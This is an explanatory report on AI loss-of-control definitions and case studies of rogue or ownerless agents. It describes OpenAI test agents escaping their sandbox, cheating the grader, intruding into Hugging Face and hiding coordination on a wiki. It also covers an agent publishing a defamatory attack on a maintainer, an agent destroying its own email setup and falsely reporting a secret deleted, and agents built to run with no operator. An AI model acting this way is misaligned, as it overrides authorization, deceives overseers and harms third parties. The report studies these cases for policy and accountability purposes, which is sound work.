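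In late 2026, New York was preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit on 17 November and that registration for large developers had opened. Governor Hochul said the state could go further and require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). On downloaded weights, such a switch would work only as long as the operator left it in place. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

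### European definitions of control and deployment

The European Union's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. By the same rule of thumb, Kimi K3.1 Pro would reach that level after about 16 trillion tokens, close to the number Moonshot used to train the much smaller K2. K3.1 Pro may therefore come under the European rules on systemic risk even if the Californian ones do not apply. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk.

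Providers of such models, usually their developers, must assess and reduce the risks. They can follow a Code of Practice that independent experts prepared and the EU's AI Office published in July 2025. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists loss of control among four risks that providers must always assess under the code, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

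The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as the risk of humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not limit "humans" to the developer and the user, so a hosting company's ability to switch off a server counts too. It depends on whether people are able to control the model, whereas California's clause on unsupervised crime depends on whether they actually supervise it. The forgotten card trader therefore lacks supervision under California's clause, although humans have not lost control of it under the European definition.

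The European definition refers to "a model", but it makes more sense to apply it to one running copy at a time. Nobody can shut down every copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so on a literal reading Moonshot caused a loss of control the day it published the weights. The code's examples of where the risk may come from, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in goals, are all things a model might do. They don't include a person deliberately giving up control, although the code does not present the list as complete.

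The AI Act defines a deployer as a person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The freelancer who set up an agent to find clients was a deployer until death. The hobbyist is probably not a deployer, at least while the trading remains a pastime. If the agent builds up a steady business, the activity may no longer seem personal, and the hobbyist could become a deployer without noticing.

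The phrase "under its authority" comes closer to the idea of a responsible human than anything in the American laws, but it creates little responsibility. Most of a deployer's duties, including assigning people to oversee the system, apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring or credit scoring, and trading cards is not one of them. Someone who builds an agent may also count as the provider of an AI system and have to make sure it tells people they are dealing with AI. That duty might apply to the hobbyist, but it would not require anyone to keep watching the agent.

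A person who modifies a model can become its provider and take on a developer's duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this of more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take a high-end graphics processor performing 400 trillion useful operations a second about 260 years. Removing a model's trained refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing power, so a hobbyist could do it without becoming a provider. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check and protects the many people who adapt models for harmless purposes, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is.

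### "Outside of anyone's control"

The *International AI Safety Report* describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate "outside of anyone's control". This is stricter than the American evasion clause because an agent that escapes its developer or user does not qualify if somebody else can still stop it. It also covers a case that the evasion clause misses, where an operator deliberately releases an agent that nobody can stop. That agent is outside anyone's control even though it obeyed its user.

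In a report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compare the definitions from the two largest expert consultations, those in the *International AI Safety Report* and the EU code. They find that the international definition applies only when there is no clear path to regaining control, whereas the EU code's also covers temporary loss. An agent that ignored the hobbyist's orders for a week and then obeyed could meet the EU definition but would not meet the international one.

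A US Senate bill quoted by Stix and colleagues defines loss of control much more broadly. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would include an AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". If going beyond either group's intentions is enough, an agent that does exactly what its operator wants could be out of control because the model's developer intended something else. That would reintroduce operation without developer authorization as a form of loss of control.

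Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions encourage people to cry wolf over minor events. They prefer to divide loss of control into degrees, using two measures. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the chain of harm. From a review of the literature they took 12 concrete scenarios, plotted them on these measures, and distinguished three degrees:

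- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. The damage stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. Containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The boundaries are not meant to be exact. The scheme is useful for separating a misbehaving shopping agent from a national emergency, which a single term cannot do. It works less well for an agent that is very hard to stop but does little damage, because such an agent is too persistent for deviation and not severe enough for bounded loss of control. Economic impact was also used as a stand-in when scenarios were placed on the graph, which makes such an agent even harder to place. An ownerless agent could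 easily be of this kind for months before it did anything serious.

Their advice on prevention covers where people use an AI system, what it can affect there, and what it is allowed to do. They recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task. With downloaded weights, the operator decides which permissions to give, and the hobbyist had already given the agent a payment account and set no end date.

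### The hobbyist's agent under each text

The agent keeps behaving as before when the hobbyist loses interest, and under most of these texts only a later event matters. The table covers three situations. In the first, the agent trades honestly and nobody watches it. In the second, it cheats some buyers of a few thousand dollars, and the hobbyist could still stop it. In the third, the hobbyist tries to stop it after the fraud and finds it has copied itself to servers nobody can locate. The American row assumes that the model is large enough to be covered.

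| Text | Trades honestly, unwatched | Cheats buyers, can be stopped | Cannot be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Nothing to report | Unsupervised theft, but far below $1 billion | Evades its user, but nothing to report without an injury or $1 billion in losses |
| EU Code of Practice | Control remains | Control remains, unless cheating shows that the hobbyist could not reliably direct it | Loss of control |
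| *International AI Safety Report* | Control remains | Control remains | Loss of control, if there is no clear path to regaining it |
| Apollo Research's degrees | No harm to classify | Deviation | Unclear, since persistence is high and severity low |

The EU entry in the last column describes a risk that the model's provider should have assessed. It does not give an official the power to shut the agent down, and the provider could not shut it down either.

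In the first situation the agent also has somebody who can stop it and whom a hosting company could probably identify from its payment records, so it is neglected rather than ownerless. If the hobbyist had rented the server under a false name, the entries in the table would be the same, because none of these definitions depends on whether anyone can identify the person in charge. But identifying that person matters most to a cheated buyer who wants the money back. The buyer would have to rely on ordinary fraud and contract law, which the RAISE Act expressly leaves in place, and would need to name someone in the claim.

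## The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026 Hugging Face knew that AI agents had broken into its systems but did not know whose they were. They turned out to be OpenAI's, running on closed models that OpenAI was testing on its own computers. Lack of authorization works well as a harm endpoint in this case because it is clear who could have given permission and that they did not give it.

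### From a test to an intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. It intended the agents to work without internet access. To measure the most the models could do, it had also switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part.

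The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but the agents rarely gave up on them. They set up an unapproved message board, reached the internet and looked for solutions, which they guessed Hugging Face might host. Most of them already had the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

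The dates below come from that account and from the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Used the message board during ExploitGym | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that stopping the run was not required |
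| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | Entered Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data | OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Remained active in OpenAI's network | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 17 July | Remained active in OpenAI's network | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
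| 19–20 July | Gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | OpenAI investigated an alert, linked its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI publicly named its models |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous agent system ran from end to end, with more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company had reported the attack to the police but could not identify the model behind it. It thought someone might have bypassed a hosted model's safeguards or used an open-weight model. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyze the attack because the hosted models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands.

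In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident". Five weeks later, it acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signs. It already monitored models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

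### Permission, direction, stopping and answering

OpenAI had permitted the evaluation, but neither it nor Hugging Face had permitted the intrusion. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), stresses that nobody had specifically authorized the actions. Some of the agents recognized this in their written reasoning. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". Another waited to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as authorization, although only Hugging Face could permit entry to its systems.

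OpenAI set the agents' tasks, but the agents chose the steps and sometimes adopted goals from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the unapproved channel between 7 and 13 July. A few refused to take part after reading what the others were doing.

OpenAI could stop all of the agents because the weights were on its own computers. It began stopping the active ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the evaluation entirely the next day. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything using that family of models, but they had missed one little-used version, which they found and shut down on 29 July. OpenAI also encrypted the main model's weights and restricted access to them. These steps would not have been enough if the model had copied itself to outside machines, as open-weight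 models have done in experiments. Being able to stop the agents was also of little use until OpenAI realized that they had left its network. Its best opportunity to stop them was probably on 27 June, when staff had connected the suspicious activity to the evaluation but let the evaluation continue.

OpenAI can also be held accountable for the agents. It has a known address and plenty of money. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve documents. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives requested a briefing.

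So far, however, OpenAI has had a lot of influence over how others examine its conduct. It brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, but chose which week of events they would review. That week did not include the decision of 27 June. METR's researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices to read the agents' messages, according to *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed* (Wright, 2026).

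The severity of this loss of control depends on the definition used. IST rates it Level 2 out of 5, because the agents moved from a test to real systems and several warning signs pointed the same way. It probably meets the EU code's definition, since for a time OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents. It does not meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI had a clear way to regain control.

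### What METR means by a rogue deployment

A few months before the intrusion, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of something similar involving AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission". METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

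The July incident only partly fits the definition. OpenAI's staff had started the agents and knew they were running, but had not approved the message board, the internet access or the intrusion. Calling this a rogue deployment requires separating the unapproved activity from the approved test that led to it. That seems reasonable, since the agents were by then running commands on another company's servers.

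METR's definition presupposes that somebody is in a position to know about the agents and entitled to permit them. Inside an AI company, that is the company's staff, so METR can write "human" without specifying which one. With a downloaded model, the word could mean at least two different people:

- If it means the developer, almost every use is rogue. Moonshot does not know who is running Kimi K3 on their own machines.
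- If it means the operator, a fraud that the operator ordered is not rogue at all, however much damage it does.

Reading it as the operator is more useful, because that reading picks out the invented freelancer's agent at about the right time. The freelancer gave permission at the start, but after the freelancer's death no human knows the agent is running. The hobbyist's neglected card-trading agent is harder to classify, because the hobbyist permitted it and knows it exists but doesn't know what it is doing.

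### The agents on the German wiki

Another group of OpenAI agents had been active outside the company since May. In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, searched the web for unauthorized agent activity and found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Reuters, 4 September). The agents had used the site's pages to share ways of cheating on tests and hiding what they did. When the site's moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups.

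The researchers had reasons to suspect OpenAI. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. This evidence is weak by itself, since anyone can invent a username or rent an Azure server. Visits to the wiki by people connected to OpenAI were stronger evidence, especially because the agents' activity stopped abruptly afterward. Unnamed insiders also told Reuters that the agents were OpenAI's, and the company acknowledged the episode on 5 September.

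The agents began posting on DseWiki on 24 May, according to a timeline by Willison, so their owner was not publicly named for 103 days. For the Hugging Face intrusion, that period lasted ten days, from 11 to 21 July.

It is unclear for how much of those 103 days OpenAI knew about the wiki activity. Reuters' sources said that officials had learned of it weeks before the article. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not give a date in its statement. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not disclose when. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that OpenAI had no duty to report the episode in the United States, which is consistent with the high threshold for incidents in California's law.

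The wiki's moderator spent hours cleaning up after the agents and had no one to complain to. The agents had no verifiable identification, which Dean Ball's proposal for agent identity might provide. Although OpenAI was running them, they might as well have been ownerless to the moderator, because outsiders could not reach a human responsible for them.

Other investigators soon found similar messages elsewhere. Satter and Seetharaman describe six sets of findings, each with more than ten further sites, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Von Arx's group counted 23, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008. Helmut Leitner, a retired programmer who hosts six of the affected wikis, said that OpenAI had not contacted him.

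### The dispute over liability

The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes that the agents' conduct would likely fall under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a human had carried it out. The act is difficult to apply here because it concerns what people intend, and no individual directed the intrusion.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a way around this in *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the firm Ballard Spahr. One provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that giving a highly capable model hacking tasks with its safeguards disabled and some connection to outside networks could be reckless. But the recklessness standard applies only to the damage. A prosecutor would still have to show that the access was intentional, and OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet.

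They also cite *United States v. Morris*, in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a programmer whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. A prosecutor could use that precedent to answer the argument that nobody was directing the agents. It is less helpful for proving intent, because Morris had deliberately released his program onto a network of other people's computers.

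A civil claim for negligence looks easier. Legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect such cases to depend on whether the company took precautions against foreseeable harm. OpenAI's own timeline would help a plaintiff, since staff saw agents getting around restrictions in May and again in June. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts could infer fault from the circumstances without examining a model's internals, as they might if a self-driving car ran a red light. Lior thinks AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy the models might share some of it.

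Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that no one could yet say. That is a fair description of criminal law, where no court has ruled on such a case. However, it is clear which company to sue, and the uncertainty is about which legal claim would succeed.

Some critics object to the word "rogue". Ahmed (2026) argues in *‘Going rogue’* that it suits technology companies, because humans seem less responsible if the public believes that agents act by themselves. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a similar point about incidents at Anthropic, where Claude models entered the systems of three organizations during tests, saying that the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Anthropic had wrongly told its models that they had no internet access, so they could mistake real systems for part of the exercise. Seth's description fits OpenAI's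 agents less well, since some recognized in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task.

The objection is still a good one when applied to OpenAI's staff. People at the company decided to reduce the safeguards, leave out the monitoring and continue the run in June. Those decisions did not authorize the intrusion, but they made it more likely. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every such decision and who approved it. They recommend this as a defense against lawsuits, but the records would also make it easier to find the people responsible.

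### The same conduct by a downloaded model

A similar incident could involve agents running on a downloaded open-weight model, on computers that an unknown person had rented to test the model's hacking skills. This is realistic because OpenAI expected open models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

Hugging Face would not have approved this intrusion either. The developer's permission would again depend on the license. Direction would also be much the same, with a person setting the task and the agents choosing the steps.

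If the model were open-weight, the answer to who could stop the agents would change most. The developer could not halt the runs or restrict access to the weights. The tester could shut down the rented computers, and so could the cloud company if it knew what they were running. But anyone else could download the same model and repeat the test the next day.

It would also be much harder to find someone to hold responsible for the damage. OpenAI identified its agents by comparing activity on its own network with Hugging Face's evidence. The developer of a downloaded model would have no such records. Hugging Face would need either a confession from the tester or the cloud company's customer records, which might contain a false name. There might be nobody to confess if the tester had died after starting the agents.

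## MJ Rathbun, an agent with a hidden operator

An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun publicly attacked a stranger. About six days later, in February 2026, its operator confessed anonymously. Until then, the people dealing with the agent did not know whether anyone was in charge of it.

### The rejected code and the attack

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The library has about 130 million downloads a month, and people propose changes to it on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Coding agents had caused a surge of poor proposals, so the maintainers required each new proposal to involve a human who could show that they understood it.

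Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement for a task that Willison noted was labeled "Good first issue". Shambaugh explains in his series of four blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that such tasks exist to teach new programmers. He had spent longer writing this one up than he would have needed to make the change himself. He closed Rathbun's proposal because it came from an AI agent. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to use.

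The agent replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its blog. The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. The post accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and presented some invented details as fact. The agent later apologized, but it left the post online and kept submitting code to other projects.

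Shambaugh was better prepared than most people would be. He recognized that the author was an AI agent, had already removed his personal information from data brokers, and had time to reply the same day. Even so, by a rough estimate, a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked to its blog and not to his account. This suggests that the attack persuaded some readers.

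Shambaugh then asked for help analyzing the agent's behavior, and a reader showed him how to collect its public actions on GitHub. He found that it had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. Hardly anyone could work like that by hand, so the record is good evidence that software carried out the actions. It is much weaker evidence about whose idea the attack was, because an operator could have sent the agent instructions at any point during that time.

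### OpenClaw and the operator's setup

Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software released about two weeks earlier that supplies most of what a model needs to work as a persistent agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. OpenClaw connects a model of the user's choice to messaging services, files and a command line. By default, it prompts the model every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, and it can also run tasks at set times. It keeps the agent's memory and instructions in text files, including one called SOUL.md that describes the agent's personality. OpenClaw sends these files to the model on every turn, and the agent can edit all of them.

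According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward in mid-February and described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer with no access to the operator's personal files. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, to schedule its own reminders for almost everything, and to blog about its work. The blog let the operator follow the agent without receiving messages from it.

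The operator also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The message did not name the models, so whether any of them was open-weight is unknown. One could have been, since OpenClaw agents can run on open models. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* gives instructions for moving an agent to them, either on a provider's servers or on the user's own hardware. Shambaugh wrote that OpenClaw agents ran on a blend of commercial and open-source models, but he was describing such agents in general. The operator's reference to providers suggests that at least some of the models ran on companies' servers, though these could still have been open-weight.

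The agent's bad behavior does not help identify the model either. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, agents running on the closed model Claude Opus and on the open-weight Kimi K2.5 both did things their owners would not have wanted. Since the license terms depend on the model, outsiders cannot tell whether this agent ran without the model developer's authorization.

Switching providers also made it harder for any one host to notice misuse and stop it. Each company would have seen only part of the agent's activity, though perhaps more than the operator assumed, since each request would have included the personality file. If one company had closed the account, the agent could have continued with the others.

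### Who was in charge, and when

The answers to the four questions changed less over time than outsiders' knowledge did.

| Question | Before the attack | While the operator was silent | After the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who permitted the use? | The operator permitted coding and blogging; matplotlib did not permit code without a human involved | Nobody was known to have permitted the attack | The operator denied having approved it |
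| Who directed the agent? | The operator set the goal and the agent chose the steps | The same, plus a reminder to be more professional | The operator, as far as anyone could tell |
| Who could stop it? | The operator | The operator, but outsiders did not know this | The operator |
| Who answered for it? | Nobody whom outsiders could identify | Nobody | An anonymous person, to the extent they chose to |

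While its operator stayed silent, Rathbun looked like an agent without an owner. Its profile listed its mission as "bootstrap my existence", which would also fit an agent built to run without an operator. When people discussed the operator's responsibility on GitHub, the agent joined in and named its own account as the one that had deployed it. It also wrongly argued that an operator could do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions, when the operator could have switched off the machine.

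Shambaugh wrote at the time that no central actor could shut such agents down. That is true of OpenClaw agents as a group, since they run on many people's computers and no company controls them all, but this agent's operator does seem to have had control of it. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down after the confession, and its GitHub account went quiet soon afterward, although that does not prove the program has stopped. The agent used GitHub for both its coding work and its blog, so GitHub could have cut it off from both earlier by closing the account, but the program itself would have kept running.

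The operator's story may also be false. Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives his odds for each:

- The agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval (75%). The personality file fits the attack, and the agent researched and published two posts of about a thousand words faster than a person could have.
- The operator ordered the attack or saw it coming and approved it (20%). Nobody can verify the operator's account, and the public has no logs of what the two said to each other.
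- A person wrote the attack, or prompted a chatbot for it, and only pretended to be an agent (5%). One early study estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

These estimates come from one person, the target of the attack, but he gives evidence both for and against his preferred explanation. The exact odds matter little for the question of ownership, because all three explanations include a person who could have prevented the attack or taken it down.

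### What an anonymous confession adds

The operator's confession is reasonable evidence that somebody could stop Rathbun. It appeared on the agent's blog, so whoever posted it had access. The agent had access too, but the message rambled, contained spelling mistakes and used a different kind of apostrophe, unlike the agent's posts, which suggests that a human wrote it. A responsible human must also be identifiable and answerable for the agent.

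The confession did not identify anyone. Shambaugh had earlier asked anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. This check helps rule out impostors, but it only proves that the claimant controls the account, and a person can pass it without giving a name.

The operator was only partly accountable for the agent. They described the setup, published the personality file and gave what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack, and nobody could make them. Shambaugh would have had to find out who they were before suing them or asking a court to order the post's removal.

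A second incident that week shows how people usually answer for a mistake. The news site Ars Technica covered the story and published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologized by name. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement. Shambaugh was not fully satisfied with the response, but he and the commenters knew who was responsible and where to complain.

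Someone who confesses anonymously therefore does not count as a responsible human, but the confession makes it much more likely that one can be found. Shambaugh discovered a few clues to the operator's location and background, which he kept to himself to avoid starting a witch hunt. Any company that had billed the operator for a model might have had better clues.

The definition of ownerless operation is ambiguous here. If "identify" means that the public can name the operator, Rathbun was ownerless at all three dates. If it means that a court or the police could find the operator by demanding records, Rathbun may have had a responsible human all along. The second meaning is more useful for a threat model because it distinguishes agents whose owners investigators could trace from agents that have no owner to find.

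### Do five-word replies count as directing an agent?

The operator described their part in the agent's daily work as "five to ten word replies" with minimal supervision. They asked what code it had fixed or whether the blog had any updates. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The length of a reply is a poor measure of how much it directs an agent, because even a short reply can approve a specific plan. In the OpenAI incident, one agent waited for the single word "GO" before it ran code on Hugging Face's systems. MJ Rathbun's operator says none of their replies approved a specific plan, because they had not read the attack before the agent published it.

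But the replies were only a small part of the operator's direction. The operator had already chosen the agent's goal, told it to schedule its own work, and told it to stop asking for guidance. Shapira and colleagues also used OpenClaw in February, but their agents rarely scheduled their own work, and usually asked people for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this, but the researchers saw no change after repairing it, except when someone gave explicit instructions. Rathbun's independence probably came largely from its operator's instructions.

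The operator directed the agent but, if their account is true, did not direct the attack. An operator who tells an agent not to ask before acting approves every later step in advance, including steps they would have rejected.

The personality file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and to champion free speech. Its main rule was not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since people usually need elaborate tricks to make a model misbehave. The operator did not know when two of the more combative lines had entered the file, and the agent may have written them itself. If so, the operator's only contribution to those lines was permission to edit the file. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote several lines, the agent added others, and the operator supervised it loosely.

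The operator's conduct is much harder to defend after the attack than before it, even if they did not direct the attack. The agent told them that people were reacting badly to a comment in which it had linked to its blog. They replied that it "should act more professional", but did not tell it to remove the post. From then on they had reason to read what it had written, and they could have deleted the post or shut the agent down.

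Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether the operator ordered the attack. Either way, personal attacks have become easy to carry out and hard to trace. This is true for the victim, but the two cases require different kinds of prevention. The threat of punishment might deter a person from ordering an attack, but it would have less effect on someone who does not know that their agent is carrying one out. The agent then needs a built-in limit, such as a rule that a human must approve anything it publishes about a named person.

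### A known owner and a disobedient agent

Unlike in the Rathbun case, everyone in *Agents of Chaos* knew who owned the agents, but the agents often obeyed other people. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, and access to a group chat and an unrestricted command line. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on the open-weight Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) on Claude Opus 4.6.

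Shapira and colleagues define an agent's owner as the person who sets it up, has administrative control over it, and can change or revoke its permissions. A non-owner is anyone else who interacts with it. The researchers looked for possible failures and did not try to measure how often they would happen. They found at least ten significant security breaches.

In one case a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, which belonged to her colleague Chris, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but revealed that a secret existed, so Natalie told it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its entire email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and did so again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then wiped the setup and lost access to its mail. Chris wrote, "You broke my toy", and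 had to reinstall it by hand.

The reset did not protect the secret, because Ash had deleted only the software on its own machine and Chris could still see the email on the mail provider's website. Ash still reported that the secret was gone. An owner who relied on Ash's reports would have been misinformed about both the damage and its purpose.

Ash had asked for confirmation before taking a drastic step, as a careful designer would want, but it asked Natalie, who had no authority over Chris's email setup. Ash also gave another non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Other agents made similar mistakes. Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number but then passed on the whole email that contained it. Doug and Mira ran commands and moved files for people who had no connection to their owner.

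Chris met every condition for a responsible human, since everyone knew who he was and he could stop Ash at any time. The damage still happened because Natalie was directing the agent for a few minutes. Having a known owner did help afterward, because the person who could repair the setup found out quickly and knew whom to ask about it. But it does not settle who should pay for such damage. Shapira and colleagues ask whether an agent's creator or the person who manipulates it is responsible for the harm, and leave the question open.

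### Hidden, negligent and malicious operators

"Hidden" describes what outsiders know about an operator, while "negligent" and "malicious" describe how the operator behaves. A negligent operator fails to supervise an agent they could stop, and a malicious one uses it to do harm. Either kind can be hidden. Rathbun's operator was hidden and probably negligent. The operator in the summer 2026 intrusion at Thailand's Ministry of Finance was hidden and malicious.

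The security company Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko published the original report on that intrusion, *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026). It describes 585 files that the attackers had left publicly readable on a server in Hong Kong. The files included stolen passwords, attack tools and the logs of an AI agent that was exploring the ministry's network. Hunt.io captured them between 9 and 13 July, the same week that OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

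The agent was Hermes, open-source software from Nous Research that, like OpenClaw, needs a separate model. The attackers ran it in a mode that let it carry out dangerous commands without asking for human approval. Hunt.io does not name the model they used. The security research group Unit 42 found that a different attacker had used Hermes mainly with DeepSeek, whose developer publishes its models' weights, but that is not evidence of which model the attackers used in the Thai case.

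Hunt.io concludes that the agent largely drove the operation, but the files support a somewhat narrower claim. Only five record the agent's actions, and they show it examining computers and searching documents. Many of the other tools were written specifically for this ministry, by a person or with an agent's help. The attackers broke into several systems, but Hunt.io found no sign that they took data out.

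Nobody was approving the agent's commands, but it had an operator who had chosen the ministry as the target, prepared the server and connected to it from another address in Hong Kong. The logs indicate that the operator told the agent to search a particular set of personnel records and other documents. Hunt.io judges with low to medium confidence that the operator speaks Chinese or knows the language very well. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that Hunt.io did not link the campaign to any known group and that the ministry had not publicly acknowledged it.

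The table compares these operators with the invented hobbyist who forgot about a card-trading agent.

| Agent | Could outsiders identify the operator? | How closely did the operator watch? | Did the operator want the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | No | Loosely, by their own account | Probably not |
| Ash | Yes | Regularly, through a shared chat | No |
| Hermes in Thailand | No | Not before each command | Yes |
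| The card trader | Probably, from payment records | Not at all | No |

Rathbun's operator and the Thai attackers both kept their agents away from anything that carried their names, but for different reasons. Rathbun's operator said they wanted to protect their personal data. That is a sensible precaution for anyone running an experimental agent, but it also makes the operator hard to find. A rule that treated every hidden operator as malicious would therefore wrongly label many cautious hobbyists.

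The type of operator also affects what a victim can do. Shambaugh publicly asked whoever had deployed Rathbun to contact him, promised them anonymity, and asked anyone who was unsure to check what their own agents had done. This was a good way to reach a negligent operator, and it may have helped bring this one forward. A malicious operator would have ignored the request, and an ownerless agent would have had nobody to read it. For the first six days, Shambaugh could not tell which of these he was dealing with, because he could have received no reply in any of the three cases.

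## Automaton and other agents built to run without an operator

The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun left it alone for days but could have switched it off at any time. Some builders want agents that earn the money for their own servers and models and so need no operator. Such an agent would keep running after its operator had gone.

### How Automaton works

Sigil Wen released Automaton, an open-source program for running agents of this kind, in February 2026. The project's README, Conway Research's *Automaton*, describes an AI that can copy itself and earn the money it needs to keep running, with "No human operator required".

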